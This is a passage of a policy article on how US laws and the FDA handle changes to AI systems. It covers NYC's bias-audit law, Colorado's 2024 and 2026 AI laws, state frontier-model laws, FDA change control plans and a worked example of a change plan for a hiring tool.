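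The law does not expressly require another audit when the tool changes. An employer could publish an audit in January, set the temperature to zero in February and rely on the January audit for the rest of the year. A lawyer might argue that a heavily modified tool is a different tool and needs its own audit, but neither the law nor the city's rules define how much change that would take.

Even a new audit could miss some changes. If a tool gives scores, the city's rules have the auditor compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In the earlier invented example, men's scores averaged 62 and women's averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 10. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the median is 61, and 54% of men and 46% of women score above it, so the audited ratio is 0.85. If the employer raises its cut-off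 from 60 to 70, the audited ratio stays the same, but the ratio of women's to men's actual pass rates falls from 0.86 to 0.75.

Enforcement has also been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the city's own review of the same companies had found one.

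### Colorado drops its retesting rule

Colorado nearly had a law that suited the problem much better. Its 2024 AI Act would have required most deployers of high-risk systems to assess them for discrimination every year, and again within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification". That meant a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Fine-tuning a hiring tool could have counted if it was likely to widen a gap between groups. The definition excluded changes from continued learning that the deployer had planned and covered in its first assessment.

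Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027. The new law imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and, according to Davis Polk, does not require impact assessments.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but redefines it as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A change that makes the system less fair without altering its use no longer counts as one.

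Such a change may instead be a "material update". This covers new versions and changes to model parameters or default settings, if the developer knows or should know that the update is likely to materially affect the tool's relevant outputs or performance. The developer must then notify deployers within a reasonable time, but neither party has to test the tool for bias. If an employer chooses a temperature other than the default, no notice is required, because the developer has not updated anything.

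Under the law, rejected applicants can ask for the tool's name and version number, but the version number won't reveal the temperature or system prompt. Many summarising tools fall outside the law if they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision, even though biased summaries may still affect who gets an interview.

The liability provisions may influence configurations more than the notices do. If a tool contributes to illegal discrimination under state law, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Contracts generally can't shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. A vendor therefore has a reason to document which temperature settings its tool supports,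 though it could define the supported range narrowly to leave employers with more of the risk.

The Colorado Attorney General's Office, which enforces the new duties, published draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft extends obligations to "midstream developers", companies between the original developer and the deployer.

### State laws on frontier models

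California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models, but these laws cover catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. None requires a developer to test whether its model treats men and women equally.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies.

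The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A firm does not become a frontier developer just by lightly fine-tuning someone else's model. The fine-tuning on 15,000 examples described earlier used roughly 90 million times less compute than the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but also requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

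| Law | What triggers the duty | What the company must do | Does it cover fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A year since the last audit | Get a new bias audit to keep using the tool | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (never took effect) | A year, or a change that creates a new discrimination risk | Assess the system again | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 law | A material update or a change of use | Notify deployers | Only indirectly |
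| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A fixed yearly cycle from 2028 | Get an independent audit | No |

A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, but harmful changes can go undetected until the next audit. Under Colorado's abandoned rule, deployers would have caught these changes sooner, but only if they recognised that a change created a risk, which is hard when the new training data look harmless.

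### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The FDA avoids some of this difficulty by setting the test before anyone makes the change. Congress authorised the agency in 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices, and in 2024 the FDA published detailed guidance on plans for devices that use AI.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan has three parts:

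1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make. Here, it might list retraining on images from two additional makes of scanner to improve accuracy. It also explains whether the changes will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks for each test and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
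3. The impact assessment compares the changed device with the original. It covers the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and how several changes might combine.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the company's application to sell the device. After approval, the company can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. If a retrained version misses a pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan.

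A company must follow the FDA's ordinary rules for any change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours instead of strokes, retraining on a type of scan the plan doesn't mention, or replacing the agreed test with an easier one. Under those rules, a change generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan itself usually needs another review.

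Because the company commits to a test without having to predict the result, the method is promising for fine-tuning.

### A change plan for a hiring tool

A hiring vendor could use the same structure to let employers choose a temperature. Suppose its tool answers yes or no in a single token and has no top-p or top-k cut-off. A plan (with invented numbers) might look like this:

1. **Permitted change.** Employers may set any temperature from 0.5 to 1. The model version, system prompt and types of job stay fixed. The software rejects other temperatures and records the setting used for each decision.
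2. **Test protocol.** The vendor tests eight temperatures, starting at 1 and reducing each by 10%, on 2,000 CVs with a man's name and a woman's name. At every temperature, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the selection-rate ratio must be at least 0.8, the four-fifths mark. The tool must also agree with experienced recruiters about as often as it does at the default setting.
3. **Impact assessment.** The vendor compares each temperature with the default and reports the worst result. It also measures how often the same CV gets different answers, which a higher temperature makes more common.

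This pass mark is stricter than it may look. Suppose the tool recommends 800 of the CVs under a man's name and 650 under a woman's, and 310 CVs get different answers under the two names. The measured ratio is 0.81, but the tool fails because the confidence interval starts at about 0.77.

The tool must pass at all eight temperatures, so testing several doesn't make it easier to pass. If its true ratio is below 0.8 at any tested temperature, it has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing there, and therefore of passing overall. The vendor still needs some margin for the temperatures in between, where, under the earlier bound, each group's selection rate could differ by up to 1.2 percentage points.

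The plan would sort later changes as follows:

| Change | Covered? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| An employer lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.6 | Yes | The software records the new setting |
| An employer wants temperature zero | No | The vendor tests greedy decoding separately |
| An employer adds an instruction to the system prompt | No | The vendor tests the new prompt across the range |
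| The vendor moves to a new model version | Only if the plan lists the update | The new version must pass all eight tests before release |
| An employer fine-tunes the tool on its own hiring records | No | The changed tool needs a new plan |

The newest commercial models no longer accept a temperature setting, so the plan could cover reasoning effort and a fixed set of system prompts instead. The vendor would have to test every option, because the temperature bound doesn't apply to these settings.

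Planned retraining also needs a safeguard against repeated testing, because a vendor could keep retraining and testing an unfair tool until it passed by luck. If an unfair tool had a 2.5% chance of passing each test, 20 independent attempts would give about a 40% chance of at least one false pass. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure, and it should use new CVs for each test.

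Tests before release also won't reveal every problem that arises with real applicants. Black and colleagues recommend that developers of widely used systems give customers an easy way to check fairness on their own data. A vendor could build this check into the tool and suspend a setting if employers' results are much worse than the published ones.

### Where change plans work and where they don't

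No US agency approves hiring tools before sale, so a vendor would have to adopt such a plan voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. Colorado's liability rules give vendors some incentive to adopt one, but the *Mobley* privilege ruling gives them a reason to hesitate, because test results that a vendor produces for business purposes or gives to a regulator are harder to keep secret in a lawsuit.

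An employer that stays within an approved range could still lose a disparate impact case if its real results were bad. This is as it should be, since its applicants may differ from the CVs in the test. (A vendor that also sells in the EU could use much of the same document to claim the AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes.)

The method works best when one identified provider controls the changes. A medical device company decides when to retrain its software, and a hiring vendor can make its product reject a temperature setting of 1.5. Both can also withdraw a version that causes problems.

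A company that releases an open-weight model, as Meta does with Llama, can publish a plan for fine-tuning it but can't make anyone follow the plan. An employer that fine-tunes Llama to screen applicants can be identified, so a law could require it to write its own plan and run the tests. Such a law would do little about someone who downloads the model and weakens its refusals at home, because regulators wouldn't know the modified model existed.
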